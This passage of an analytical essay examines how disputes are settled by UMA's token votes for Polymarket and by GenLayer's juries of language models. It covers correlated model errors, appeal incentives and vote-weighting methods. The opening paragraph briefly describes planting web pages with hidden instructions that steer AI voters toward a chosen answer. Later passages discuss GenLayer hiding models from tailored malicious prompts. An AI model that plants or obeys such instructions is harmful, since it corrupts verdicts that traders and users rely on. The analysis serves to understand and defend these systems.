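An attacker can also create misleading evidence. Bribery requires an offer to many voters, but one false page can influence all of them if it ranks highly in the search results they share. The page might contain an invented news report, or instructions for language models to give a particular answer, which human readers might never notice. Altering a data feed that every voter consults would have the same effect. The voters can remain honest, so neither secret ballots nor penalties for lying would help. Kota raises the danger of planted sources but does not test it.

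Separate sources reduce the risk if they fail independently. Suppose each source misleads its readers on 5% of questions. If all voters use the same source, the verdict is wrong 5% of the time. If they are divided equally among three independent sources and otherwise make no mistakes, the verdict is wrong only when at least two sources fail together, which happens on about 0.7% of questions. Real sources will be less independent, because search engines cover much of the same web and an attacker can plant the same story in several places.

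Using different models does not remove the need for different sources. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that a variety of models does not prevent financial agents from herding if they all interact in the same environment. Different models may still respond differently to a planted page, and Kota suggests calling in human reviewers when the vote splits. But if the page convinces every model, the vote will be unanimous and will not trigger a review.

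## Token-weighted votes on disputed facts

Each model had one vote in Kota's tests. UMA's oracle, which settles disputed questions for the prediction market Polymarket, instead weights each vote by the number of tokens its owner has staked, so a few owners can outvote everyone else. If owners let AI agents vote for them, a single model can control most of the voting weight even when no single owner does.

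### From a proposal to a vote

Polymarket's users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a ceasefire by a certain date. Polymarket's documentation describes how the outcome becomes official:

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, usually $750.
2. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to post a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
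3. If someone disputes the answer, a new round begins with a fresh proposal.
4. If someone disputes that proposal too, holders of UMA's token vote. They have at least 24 hours to debate the question on the chat service Discord, and voting then takes about two days.
5. Whoever wins the dispute recovers their bond and receives half of the loser's.

Few Polymarket markets go to a vote. The company told Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, that 0.21% did over twelve months. But Devor counted 354 votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Token holders may not make the final decision, because in the newer contracts described in OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also resolve a market.

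Most markets accept proposals only from approved addresses, according to PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist*, although the documentation presents proposing as open to anyone. To qualify, an address needs at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, manages the list and can depart from these criteria. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports 177 addresses on the list and a 68% fall in disputes in the first month of enforcement. Anyone can still dispute a proposal.

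### Thresholds and penalties

UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives the rules for the vote. Voters commit to hidden votes and reveal them later, as in SchellingCoin. An answer wins only if voters cast at least 5 million tokens and holders of 65% of all staked tokens choose it. Otherwise the vote "rolls" to the next round, and everyone votes again.

The 65% threshold dates from 2025, when *Increase SPAT to 65%*, a proposal on UMA's forum, recommended raising it from 50% so that narrow majorities could no longer settle disputes. The threshold applies to all staked tokens, so abstentions count against every answer. At the average turnout of 92% given in the proposal, an answer needs about 71% of the votes cast to win.

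In the year before the proposal, fourteen votes had gone beyond the first round, where the leading answer averaged 45%. Thirteen of them passed in the second round, with an average majority of 77%, and the last passed in the third with 59%. The proposal presents this as evidence that voters reach a stronger consensus when they have more time. But hashing hides votes only within a round. By the second round, voters can know which answer led in the first, and they can avoid a penalty by joining it. New evidence or a clarification of the rules could also produce these figures, so the figures don't show that the later verdicts were more accurate.

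Voters earn tokens for staking, however they vote. The incentive to vote with the majority comes from a penalty for each vote that is missed or differs from the verdict. The penalty was 0.1% of the voter's stake when UMA launched the current design in 2023. Voters who sided with the verdict share the penalties in proportion to their stakes.

These penalties and rewards are small compared with the bets. At the price of 51 cents per token that Devor gives, a holder of one million tokens has $510,000 at stake and loses $510 by voting against the verdict. If holders of 2% of the stake are penalised, the same holder earns about $10 by voting with the verdict. If this holder also has a bet worth $100,000 when the false answer wins, lying is profitable at any chance of deciding the outcome above about 0.5%, by the earlier formula for voters with an interest in the verdict.

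### Concentrated votes and unclear words

In March 2025, token holders voted on how to settle a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. They settled it as yes, although the two governments had not announced an agreement. Traders alleged that one holder had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules but refused to refund the losers.

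A holder with a quarter of the votes cannot decide an answer alone. With full turnout, that holder would have needed a third of the remaining votes to reach the 50% threshold then in force. The 65% threshold raises that share to 53%. Other voters may have voted yes because they honestly thought the evidence supported it, or because they expected the large holder to win and wanted to avoid the penalty.

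The other dispute was about the meaning of "suit". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market in which traders exchanged over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the jacket and trousers did not match. The final vote was no. Losing traders complained of centralised power and subjective judgement, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

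Everyone could see what Zelenskyy was wearing, but the dispute was over whether it counted as a suit. Dividing the tokens among more owners might have prevented the alleged abuse in the minerals market, but it would not have settled this question. Polymarket needed to define "suit" in the rules before trading began.

Unclear wording also makes concentrated votes more powerful, because it splits the other voters. If they divide 60 to 40 in favour of the true answer, a holder who casts 25% of all votes for the false answer raises its share to 55%. That would have won under the old threshold, but under the current one the vote would roll. Disputes over wording have continued. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that a June 2026 market with $345 million at issue depended on whether an agreement with Iran counted as "permanent".

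### Clarifications that voters follow

Polymarket sometimes adds a note to a market's rules during a dispute, and UMA displays these notes in its voting app. They give voters an obvious answer to converge on.

One of Devor's examples is a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. A voter with about 10% of the voting power then announced a yes vote on Discord, and the market's odds of yes rose to 96.5%. Commit-reveal voting could not prevent this, because voters can announce their choices whenever they like. When Polymarket said there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to no.

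A later dispute was over a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket added a note that day that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. About 98.6% of the voting power then went to "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

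There was little doubt that the sale had happened. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) notes that versions of the market with later deadlines had already resolved to "yes" without dispute. "No" was therefore a false answer to whether Strategy had sold bitcoin in May, but the correct one under the clarified rules. A voter who applied those rules could honestly vote for an outcome that many traders considered untrue.

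The 98.6% is also weak evidence that the voters judged the case independently, since they had all seen the same note. AI agents would probably respond similarly, as different models did when given a shared instruction in Aharon and colleagues' puzzles.

### Who holds the votes

Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, investigated UMA's voters for The Wall Street Journal. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarises the newspaper's findings:

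- In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.
- At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts.
- In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

A Bloomberg analysis quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* found similar concentration, with nine wallets accounting for about half of the tokens voted in Polymarket disputes. Counting wallets can understate concentration because one owner may use several wallets, as traders alleged had happened in the minerals market.

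Devor found conflicts of interest more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 markets settled by a vote, 36 had voters with active bets on the outcome, and those voters always sided with their bets. The two counts may differ because the journalists used different samples or different ways of linking wallets to accounts.

Someone who sincerely believes that the answer is no will bet on no and vote no, so a vote that matches a bet doesn't prove dishonesty. To find dishonest votes, an investigator would have to look at markets where the evidence clearly contradicted the voter's bet. Lambur told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcomes, and Polymarket argued that the penalties discourage voting against a verifiable outcome. But the penalties depend on the verdict, so they discourage a lie only if the voter expects the true answer to win the vote.

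Some voters defend voting on markets in which they hold positions. Chepkova quotes one, known as Scout, who admitted doing so and argued that people without a bet know too little to judge. The argument has some force because a voter with money at risk has a reason to investigate, but that voter also has a reason to hide an unwelcome result. In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

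### Models that agree with the voters

Language models are attractive replacements for these voters because they have no bets of their own. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed markets that later reached a final outcome. Each model searched the web and answered three times per market, and was told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Its most common answer became its verdict.

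| Model | Matched the final outcome | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

Wen and colleagues treated UMA's outcome as the truth, so these figures measure agreement with the oracle rather than accuracy. If the oracle was right on 90% of the markets, a perfect model would match it 90% of the time, while a model that copied all its mistakes would match it 100% of the time. Given its score, DeepSeek's accuracy could then be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. It would be near the top if DeepSeek disagreed with the oracle mainly where the oracle was wrong, and near the bottom if it repeated the oracle's mistakes and added its own.

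The sample probably also includes markets that were settled without a token vote. After a first dispute, a new proposal follows, and the market closes if nobody challenges it. Wen and colleagues give this sequence as a typical case. Some of the models' agreement may therefore be with an unchallenged proposer, on easier questions than those that reached a vote. Some models may also have seen later reports of the outcome despite their instructions.

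The three best models disagreed with the oracle on 27, 28 and 31 markets. Wen and colleagues did not report how many of these markets overlapped, which would be more informative than the models' separate scores. If the disagreements were independent, all three models would be expected to disagree with the oracle on fewer than one market. A much larger overlap would mean either that the models shared mistakes or that the oracle was wrong and they were right, and someone would have to check those markets separately to tell which. The answer would matter in a system where a fixed model decides first and only a supermajority of voters can overrule it.

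The models were much worse at predicting which markets would lead to disputes. Given only the rules and dates, the best of four models was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues inferred that the clarity of the wording is not decisive. The models' poor accuracy is weak evidence for this, because an ambiguity may not be visible until an event falls between two readings, as Zelenskyy's outfit did.

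### Adding up stake by model

The last column of the table matters if token holders let models vote for them. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the markets, so a thousand wallets that used it with the same instructions would vote almost identically. UMA's contracts already let an owner delegate voting to a second wallet that cannot withdraw the stake. An owner could give that wallet to an AI agent and risk losing tokens only through penalties. Developers can also build pools in which one delegate votes for many owners.

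Suppose that six owners hold all the staked tokens:

| Owner | Share of the stake | How the owner decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | Model X |
| B | 20% | Model Y |
| C | 18% | Model X |
| D | 14% | Model X |
| E | 12% | Own research |
| F | 12% | Model X |

Each owner has less than a quarter of the stake, and at least four of them would have to agree to pass an answer. But model X controls 68% of the stake, above the 65% threshold, so its answer wins whatever B and E do.

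The effect on accuracy is large. Suppose each way of deciding is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, everyone votes, and copies of model X always agree. The table compares this electorate with one in which all six owners have the same stakes but make independent mistakes.

| Result of the first round | Six independent owners | Four owners using model X |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer passes | 94.5% | 90% |
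| The false answer passes | 0.08% | 10% |
| The vote rolls | 5.4% | 0% |

Independent voters rarely pass a false answer because their mistakes usually split the vote, and a split vote rolls over to another round. Voters using model X all make the same mistakes, so their votes never split and the higher threshold doesn't stop them. If F switched to an unrelated model, the remaining X voters would hold 56% of the stake and could no longer pass an answer alone. They could still block any other answer, as could voters from any model lineage with more than 35% of the stake.

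Adding up stake by lineage requires deciding which models belong together. If Y were a retrained version of X, together they would control 88% of the stake. Even unrelated lineages can share mistakes, as Kohli's and Chen's measurements showed, so the total for one lineage may understate how much of the stake will err together. Blockchains also don't record which model chose a vote, although they do record payments, which is how journalists could link wallets to traders.

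Agents with different models may still rely on the same material. UMA's voting app gives all voters a summary of the Discord debate written by a language model. According to UMA's *Discord Summaries*, the model removes repeated arguments but does not check facts, and voters should verify the summary. The app also provides the original comments, but voters who skip them will all miss anything the summary leaves out.

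Shared models can prevent a vote from taking place. According to Stocktwits' *UMA Trains GPT To Admit Doubt*, an AI proposer built by UMA already submits answers, which token holders can challenge. UMA also encourages people to write bots that dispute doubtful proposals. If those bots used the same model as a proposer, they would tend to accept its mistakes. A false answer would then become final after two hours unless a person or a different model objected.

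Replacing token holders with computers does not necessarily remove the problem, because the computers may all use the same source. Hyperliquid, a competing platform, settles markets with automated newsfeed software run by the computers that maintain its blockchain, according to The Defiant.

### A correct voter against a mistaken majority

Suppose owner E has solid evidence that model X is wrong. Under the launch rules, voting for the truth will cost E 0.1% of the stake. Abstaining will cost the same, because the penalty also applies to missed votes. E can avoid the loss only by voting with X, and can predict X's answer by running the model.

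Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, in *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, analysed how such payments affect jurors who don't care about the verdict. Each juror chooses how much effort to put into a case, then votes either for the answer this effort suggests or against it. Effort moves well-informed jurors closer to the truth and misinformed jurors further from it. Jurors don't know which kind they are, but they can compare their opinions on past cases with the verdicts. Those who usually agree with the verdicts do best by voting for what they believe, while those who usually disagree do best by voting against it.

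Let Q be how much more a juror expects to earn by voting for the truth than by voting for the falsehood. In one of Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's examples, effort x leads a well-informed juror to the true answer with probability

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) / 2.

With no effort, the juror is right half the time. The most profitable effort is ln(|Q|/2) if Q is above 2 or below −2, and zero otherwise. When Q is 4, the juror makes an effort of 0.69, finds the true answer 75% of the time and votes for it. When most others vote for the falsehood, Q might be −4. The payment then motivates the same effort, and the juror finds the true answer just as often but votes for the false one.

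Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also proved that every equilibrium has a mirror image in which all the jurors reverse their votes, so if the verdict is probably right in one, it is equally likely to be wrong in the other. It is also always an equilibrium for all the jurors to make no effort.

In a simulation, 100 jurors first voted honestly and then adjusted to the results over 50 rounds. Payments large enough to motivate jurors strengthened the jury's initial tendency, so a mostly well-informed jury almost always found the truth and a mostly misinformed one almost always chose the falsehood. If jurors made too little effort in the first round, the verdict was close to random.

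These jurors have one vote each and make independent mistakes. Caragiannis and Schwartzbach consider it reasonable to expect that jurors are well informed on average, but that assumption is riskier when most of the stake follows one model. If X misreads a certain kind of source, 68% of the stake is misinformed at once on every question that depends on such sources. Careful research on those questions will keep leading to penalties for E, so a strategic E will start to vote with X. The verdicts will then look more unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind about the facts.

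An honest dissenter who refuses to adapt loses influence as well as money. Suppose that E is always right, X is wrong on 5% of votes, and UMA holds 354 votes a month, as in March 2026. At the launch penalty, E's stake would shrink by about 19% in a year, before any rewards. Those tokens would go to the owners who had voted for the false answers, increasing their weight in later votes. Staking rewards would not restore E's share, because all owners receive them in proportion to their stakes.

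Dissent can still affect the outcome if it keeps the leading answer below 65%. The vote then rolls to another round, where the dissenters can present their evidence. E would need more than 35% of the stake on its side, but E and B together have only 32%.

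## Networks whose jurors are language models

UMA's token holders may let a language model vote for them, but GenLayer, a blockchain for contracts that require judgement, expects every voter to use one. Its contracts can read web pages and settle matters such as insurance claims. The voters, called validators, are the computers that run the network, and they answer the contracts' questions. If someone appeals a verdict, a larger jury of validators decides. GenLayer bases this design on Condorcet's jury theorem, but if all the jurors use the same model, a larger jury helps only on questions that the model gets right more often than not.

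### How GenLayer reaches a verdict

GenLayer calls its procedure Optimistic Democracy. It works as follows:

1. The network draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader, according to GenLayer's step-by-step account.
2. The leader runs the contract, including any questions for its language model, and proposes a result.
3. The other validators run the contract with their own models and submit encrypted votes on the leader's result.
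4. The leader reveals its data, and the validators reveal their votes.
5. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result provisionally and opens a window for appeals. Otherwise it may appoint a new leader or mark the question as undetermined.

Two models rarely produce the same wording, so the contract's developer decides what counts as agreement. The developer can require a validator to match the leader's output exactly, have the validator's model judge whether the two outputs are equivalent, or have the validator only check the leader's result against stated criteria. In the third case, every validator sees the leader's result before voting, and a wrong result may change their answers, as wrong answers from peers did in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. Encrypting the votes does not prevent this influence.

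Anyone can appeal by posting a bond. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators first vote on whether to reopen the case. If they vote to reopen it, a new leader produces a new result, and the original and new validators review it together. Successful appellants earn a reward, and unsuccessful ones may lose their bond. The jury roughly doubles with each appeal, from 5 to 11, 23, 47 and 95, according to *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, and it can reach 1,000.

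GenLayer's general overview instead describes the larger jury as "fresh", which suggests that the original jurors leave. If the original five stay on an 11-member jury and repeat a unanimous wrong vote, all six new jurors must vote against them to change the verdict.

### Paying jurors to join the majority

GenLayer is a Schelling-point mechanism because it can only judge validators' votes by comparing them with each other. According to its *Economic Model*, validators stake tokens and earn rewards for "correctly validating" transactions, but the network has no list of correct answers to check votes against. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* describes a system, still unfinished in January 2026, that rewards validators in the majority and penalises those in the minority.

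It is less clear how much a dissenter would lose. GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration*, a guide for validators, warns that a weak model can lead to slashing, which means losing part of the stake. But GenLayer's page about slashing lists only missed deadlines as offences.

A validator could save money by accepting every leader's result without running a model. GenLayer estimated that skipping the model would make no economic sense if validators earned 60 to 100 times the cost of running it. At those earnings, ignoring penalties, running the model is worthwhile if it raises the validator's chance of joining the majority by more than 1 to 1.7 percentage points.

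A validator with a better model than the leader's could easily achieve that. But if all the validators use the same model as the leader, running it again gains them nothing, because the leader's answer is at least as likely to match the majority as a second run would be. No reward, however large, then makes the second run worth its cost. If every validator reasoned this way, the jury's verdict would rest on a single run.

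### Test networks and hidden models

GenLayer was still in testing in early 2026. Its roadmap sets out three test networks, Asimov, Bradbury and Clarke, before the main network. Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (March 2026) described Bradbury as the next step towards the main network's launch. Some projects already used GenLayer's Studio in production, but Studio is a centralised simulation of the network, not a jury of separate operators.

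Commercial interest has since grown. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that an open standard for disputes between AI agents that trade for people or businesses launched in July. A March listing by Heurist (2026) describes an early version on a test network. The contract settled at once if the two parties agreed. Otherwise, they submitted evidence, and an AI jury on GenLayer found for one of them or returned "undetermined".

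Little is known about the models that GenLayer's validators run. GenLayer wrote in an older overview that each validator connects to a different language model, but under the current guide operators choose the model, so many can choose the same one. The choice hardly mattered on the Asimov network, because it ran no real contracts and partner companies supplied free model access.

The guide recommends Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash for accuracy, and DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick for lower cost. It also directs validators to companies that offer free credits. One of these companies offers Llama 3, Hermes 3 and Qwen 3, although Hermes 3 is a retrained version of Llama.

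By default, the software tries an operator's available models in arbitrary order. Operators can switch to a fixed order by copying an included configuration file. In the guide's example, the fixed order sends text questions to DeepSeek V3.2 first. If operators copy the file without changing it, one model could dominate the network without anyone planning it.

GenLayer hides which model answers a request so that an attacker cannot tailor a malicious prompt to it, and argues that an attacker would have to fool most of the models on a jury. But if most jurors use DeepSeek, an attacker only has to fool that one model.

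Hiding the models also prevents outsiders from counting how many jurors share a lineage. As of January 2026, GenLayer had yet to build a way for validators to report their models or to measure how correlation between models affects verdicts. It suggested rewarding validators that run the least-used models, but a validator could claim to run a rare model while using a common one.

The payments may discourage model diversity. For an appeal with 1,000 validators, GenLayer advises running the most powerful model available, because it is the most likely to agree with the majority. If all validators follow this advice, the largest juries could contain fewer model lineages than the small juries whose errors they are supposed to correct.

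### Random seeds and independent votes

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (2025) argues that jurors can be independent even if they all use one model. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a number called a seed determines those choices. If each juror has its own seed, the paper argues, their votes are statistically independent, like repeated rolls of a loaded die. The paper is signed "JM", and GenLayer's roadmap names a JM among the three people who drafted the project's original white paper.

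This is correct if the question, prompt and evidence are fixed and no juror sees another's answer. Each run of the model is then a separate draw with the same probability p of answering that question correctly, and someone who already knows p learns nothing from one vote about the next.

The probability p that a model votes correctly is unknown and varies from question to question. One wrong vote raises the probability that other votes are wrong, because the question may be one the model usually gets wrong. Requiring votes to be independent for a given p is also a weak condition. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every run meets it, because p is zero and every vote is certain in advance.

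JM acknowledges that validators may share a bias and treats this as a separate problem. It claims only that a growing jury converges on a "limit decision", the majority view of all the validators, whether or not that view is true. In its version of Condorcet's theorem, p is the probability that a validator votes with this majority. On a yes-or-no question, the average p is above one half by definition unless the validators are evenly split, so the theorem's condition holds even when the majority is wrong.

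Attackers can change the limit decision. If they hold a share α of the votes, the honest validators reach the same decision as before only if

p ≥ 1 / (2(1 − α)).

p must be at least 56% with 10% attackers and at least 71% with 30%. If a question splits the honest validators 60 to 40, attackers with about 17% of the votes can reverse the decision.

JM suggests reducing bias by telling validators to reason in different roles, such as a sceptical lawyer or a financial auditor. This would help if the roles changed which questions the model got wrong. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt made little difference to the correlations, but assigning a role is a larger change.

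### What an appeal to the same model can correct

Random seeds don't solve the problem of questions that mislead the model, as a variant of the earlier example shows. Suppose one question in ten is misleading, and a model is right 30% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 84%. All the validators run this model with separate seeds, and each appeal goes to a fresh jury.

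| Jurors | Right on an ordinary question | Wrong on a misleading question | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| 23 | Nearly 100% | 97.9% | 90.2% |
| 47 | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 95 | Nearly 100% | 99.998% | 90.0% |

As the jury grows, it becomes almost certain to get a misleading question wrong. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls this the "dark side" of Condorcet's theorem. Overall accuracy therefore approaches 90%, the share of ordinary questions. A jury of five does slightly better because it sometimes gets a misleading question right by chance.

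The jurors' errors have a correlation of 0.24 across all the questions. By the formula for effective votes, five jurors are worth 2.5 independent votes and 95 are worth 4.0.

The value of appeals also depends on which verdicts people challenge. A jury of five is wrong on 9.1% of questions, and about 92% of those errors are on misleading questions. If people appealed every wrong verdict and no right ones, a jury of 95 would correct almost all the errors on ordinary questions, raising accuracy from 90.9% to 91.6%. If the losing side always appealed, accuracy would fall to 90.0%, because the larger jury would also overturn verdicts that the smaller jury got right by chance.

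GenLayer suggests that potential appellants run a state-of-the-art model to predict the vote before they decide whether to appeal. This helps them avoid losing their bonds, but it leads them to challenge verdicts that a larger jury would change, whether or not those verdicts are false. On a misleading question, an appeal against a wrong verdict to a fresh jury of 11 succeeds 8% of the time, so the reward would have to be about 12 times the bond for the appellant to break even. An appeal against a right verdict succeeds 92% of the time, so it would be profitable even if the reward were a tenth of the bond.

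A more divided jury can be a sign that a question is misleading. In the example, a jury of 95 splits about 90% to 10% on ordinary questions and 70% to 30% on misleading ones, so the network could send the more divided cases to people.

That works only because the example contains no questions the model gets right 70% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that the probability of a split is the same whichever side is right. A model that gets a question wrong on almost every run would produce a nearly unanimous jury, just as it would on an easy question.

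Some dissent is normal even on a good panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculated that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers take each side 61% of the time.

They also warn that average accuracy on a benchmark is not the same as accuracy on a particular question. In the example, unanimous verdicts by five jurors are wrong 3.1% of the time. Someone who assumed each juror was right 84% of the time on every question would expect only about one in 4,000 to be wrong.

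### Larger juries with other lineages

An appeal can correct an error on a misleading question if enough of the new jurors use models that are not misled. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) cites a 1989 proof by Owen and colleagues that a growing jury of independent voters converges on the truth if their average reliability is above one half. Suppose that a share m of the jurors use the misled model, which is right 30% of the time, and the others are right with probability h. The condition is then

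0.3m + h(1 − m) > 0.5.

If the others are right 80% of the time, the misled model can have up to 60% of the votes. If they are right 60% of the time, it can have only a third. The table shows how often a jury of 95 reaches the right verdict on such a question, assuming the jurors vote independently once the question is fixed.

| Jurors using the misled model | Others right 80% of the time | Others right 60% of the time | Others right 40% of the time |
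|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly 100% | 98% | 2% |
| One third | 99.9% | 49% | 0.3% |
| Half | 88% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Two thirds | 24% | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

Jurors from other lineages can therefore turn an almost certain error into an almost certain correction, but only if they don't make the same mistake. The last column shows the result when they do, as different models often did in the test on Colombian law.

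Making the jury larger doesn't by itself bring in other model lineages. A random draw from the same pool of validators gives each model roughly its share of the pool, and a larger draw matches those shares more closely. If 70% of the validators use the misled model and the rest are right 80% of the time, average reliability is 45%, so enlarging the jury through further appeals makes a wrong verdict more likely.

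Users can also skip the appeals and pay for all the validators to vote at once, according to GenLayer's *Finality*. They get a final answer sooner, but it still depends on the mix of models in the network. To correct an error the models share, the network would have to choose appeal jurors whose models come from different lineages, so it would need to know which model each juror runs.

### Jurors that deliberate and models that propose

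*Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different design, a research prototype in which language models discuss a question over several rounds. The models must agree unanimously on problems with a definite answer, but can reach degrees of agreement on questions of priority or policy. The researchers report that the models converged and that the system was feasible.

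GenLayer hides votes to keep jurors from copying each other, whereas this prototype depends on jurors changing their minds. Discussion could help if one model found evidence that the others had missed. But models abandon correct answers when others disagree, so unanimity after a discussion is weaker evidence than unanimity among separate votes. Reaching agreement through discussion also removes the split that might have warned users about a misleading question.

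UMA's AI proposer has a narrower role, because token holders can overrule it. Disputing its answer can bring in voters who do their own research, whereas appealing a GenLayer verdict brings in more language models.

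## Counting votes by how independent the models are

A network that cannot choose its jurors can still give redundant votes less weight. This works when the redundancy comes from a few identifiable voters, but does little when every voter shares some of the same errors. This weighting also gives operators a reason to hide which model they run.

### Weights for independent voters

Most weighting methods build on a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. They assumed that each voter has fixed error rates and that votes are independent given the true answer. On a yes-or-no question, a voter who is right with probability p on both kinds of answer should then get the weight

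log(p / (1 − p)).

A voter who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one who guesses gets zero.

The method doesn't need to know any correct answers in advance. It treats the majority verdicts as provisionally true, estimates each voter's accuracy from how often their votes match those verdicts, recalculates the verdicts by weighting each vote by its voter's estimated accuracy, and repeats until nothing changes.

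This procedure can fail when a panel includes copies of one model. Suppose five copies always vote alike and are right 80% of the time, while four other voters make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time. The copies win every initial vote, so they appear to be 100% accurate, while the better voters appear to be 74% accurate. The verdicts never change, so they stay right 80% of the time. If the aggregator counted the copies as one voter, its verdicts would be right 98.7% of the time.

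### Estimating the dependence between voters

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) drops the assumption of independence. An Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets that tend to line up with each other. Write vⱼ = 1 if voter j says yes and 0 if not. For each possible true answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

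exp(the sum of hⱼvⱼ over all voters + the sum of Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ over all pairs).

Here hⱼ is voter j's own tendency to say yes, and Wⱼₖ is the coupling between voters j and k. If all other votes stay the same, a yes from voter k multiplies the odds of a yes from voter j by e to the power Wⱼₖ. A coupling of 0.40 raises those odds by about half.

If the couplings between voters are the same whichever answer is true, the best verdict is still a weighted vote, but with corrected weights. If the couplings depend on which answer is true, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that, in that case, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors no matter how many voters are added, even if each voter is better than chance.

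An example that fits their theorem shows why. Suppose that the panel is very large and the answer is yes half the time. When the answer is no, 70% vote no. When the answer is yes, 90% vote the same way, for yes four times in five and for no the rest of the time. A 90% vote for no therefore proves that the answer is yes, because only 70% vote no when the answer is no. A method that assumes independence treats the 90% vote as overwhelming evidence for no, so it is wrong on 10% of all questions.

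The researchers tested the method with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. The aggregator learned the couplings from the votes, without being given the correct answers.

| Accuracy | Plain majority | Weighted, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, separate couplings |
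|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summarisation | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising version beat the weighted vote by a large margin, 7 to 10 percentage points, but it had 1,000 to 3,000 items per task to learn from. Ten voters form 45 pairs, and a new oracle would have few past votes from which to estimate that many couplings. The table also omits the best single model, which often beat the whole panel in Kohli's tests.

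The couplings show how much a shared developer matters:

| Average coupling between | Relevance | Toxicity | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models | 0.400 | 0.441 | 0.316 |
| Meta models | 0.397 | 0.488 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek models | 0.475 | 0.572 | 0.098 |
| Models from different developers | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.111 |

Models from the same developer were usually more strongly coupled than models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus were the most strongly coupled pair on all three tasks. But on summarisation, the two DeepSeek models were less coupled than the average pair from different developers. On relevance, a shared developer made little difference. An aggregator that discounted votes by developer would therefore discount some pairs too much and others too little.

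### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

*Beyond Majority Voting* proposes two simpler rules. Optimal Weight extends the formula for independent voters to questions with K possible answers. A voter with accuracy x gets the weight

log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

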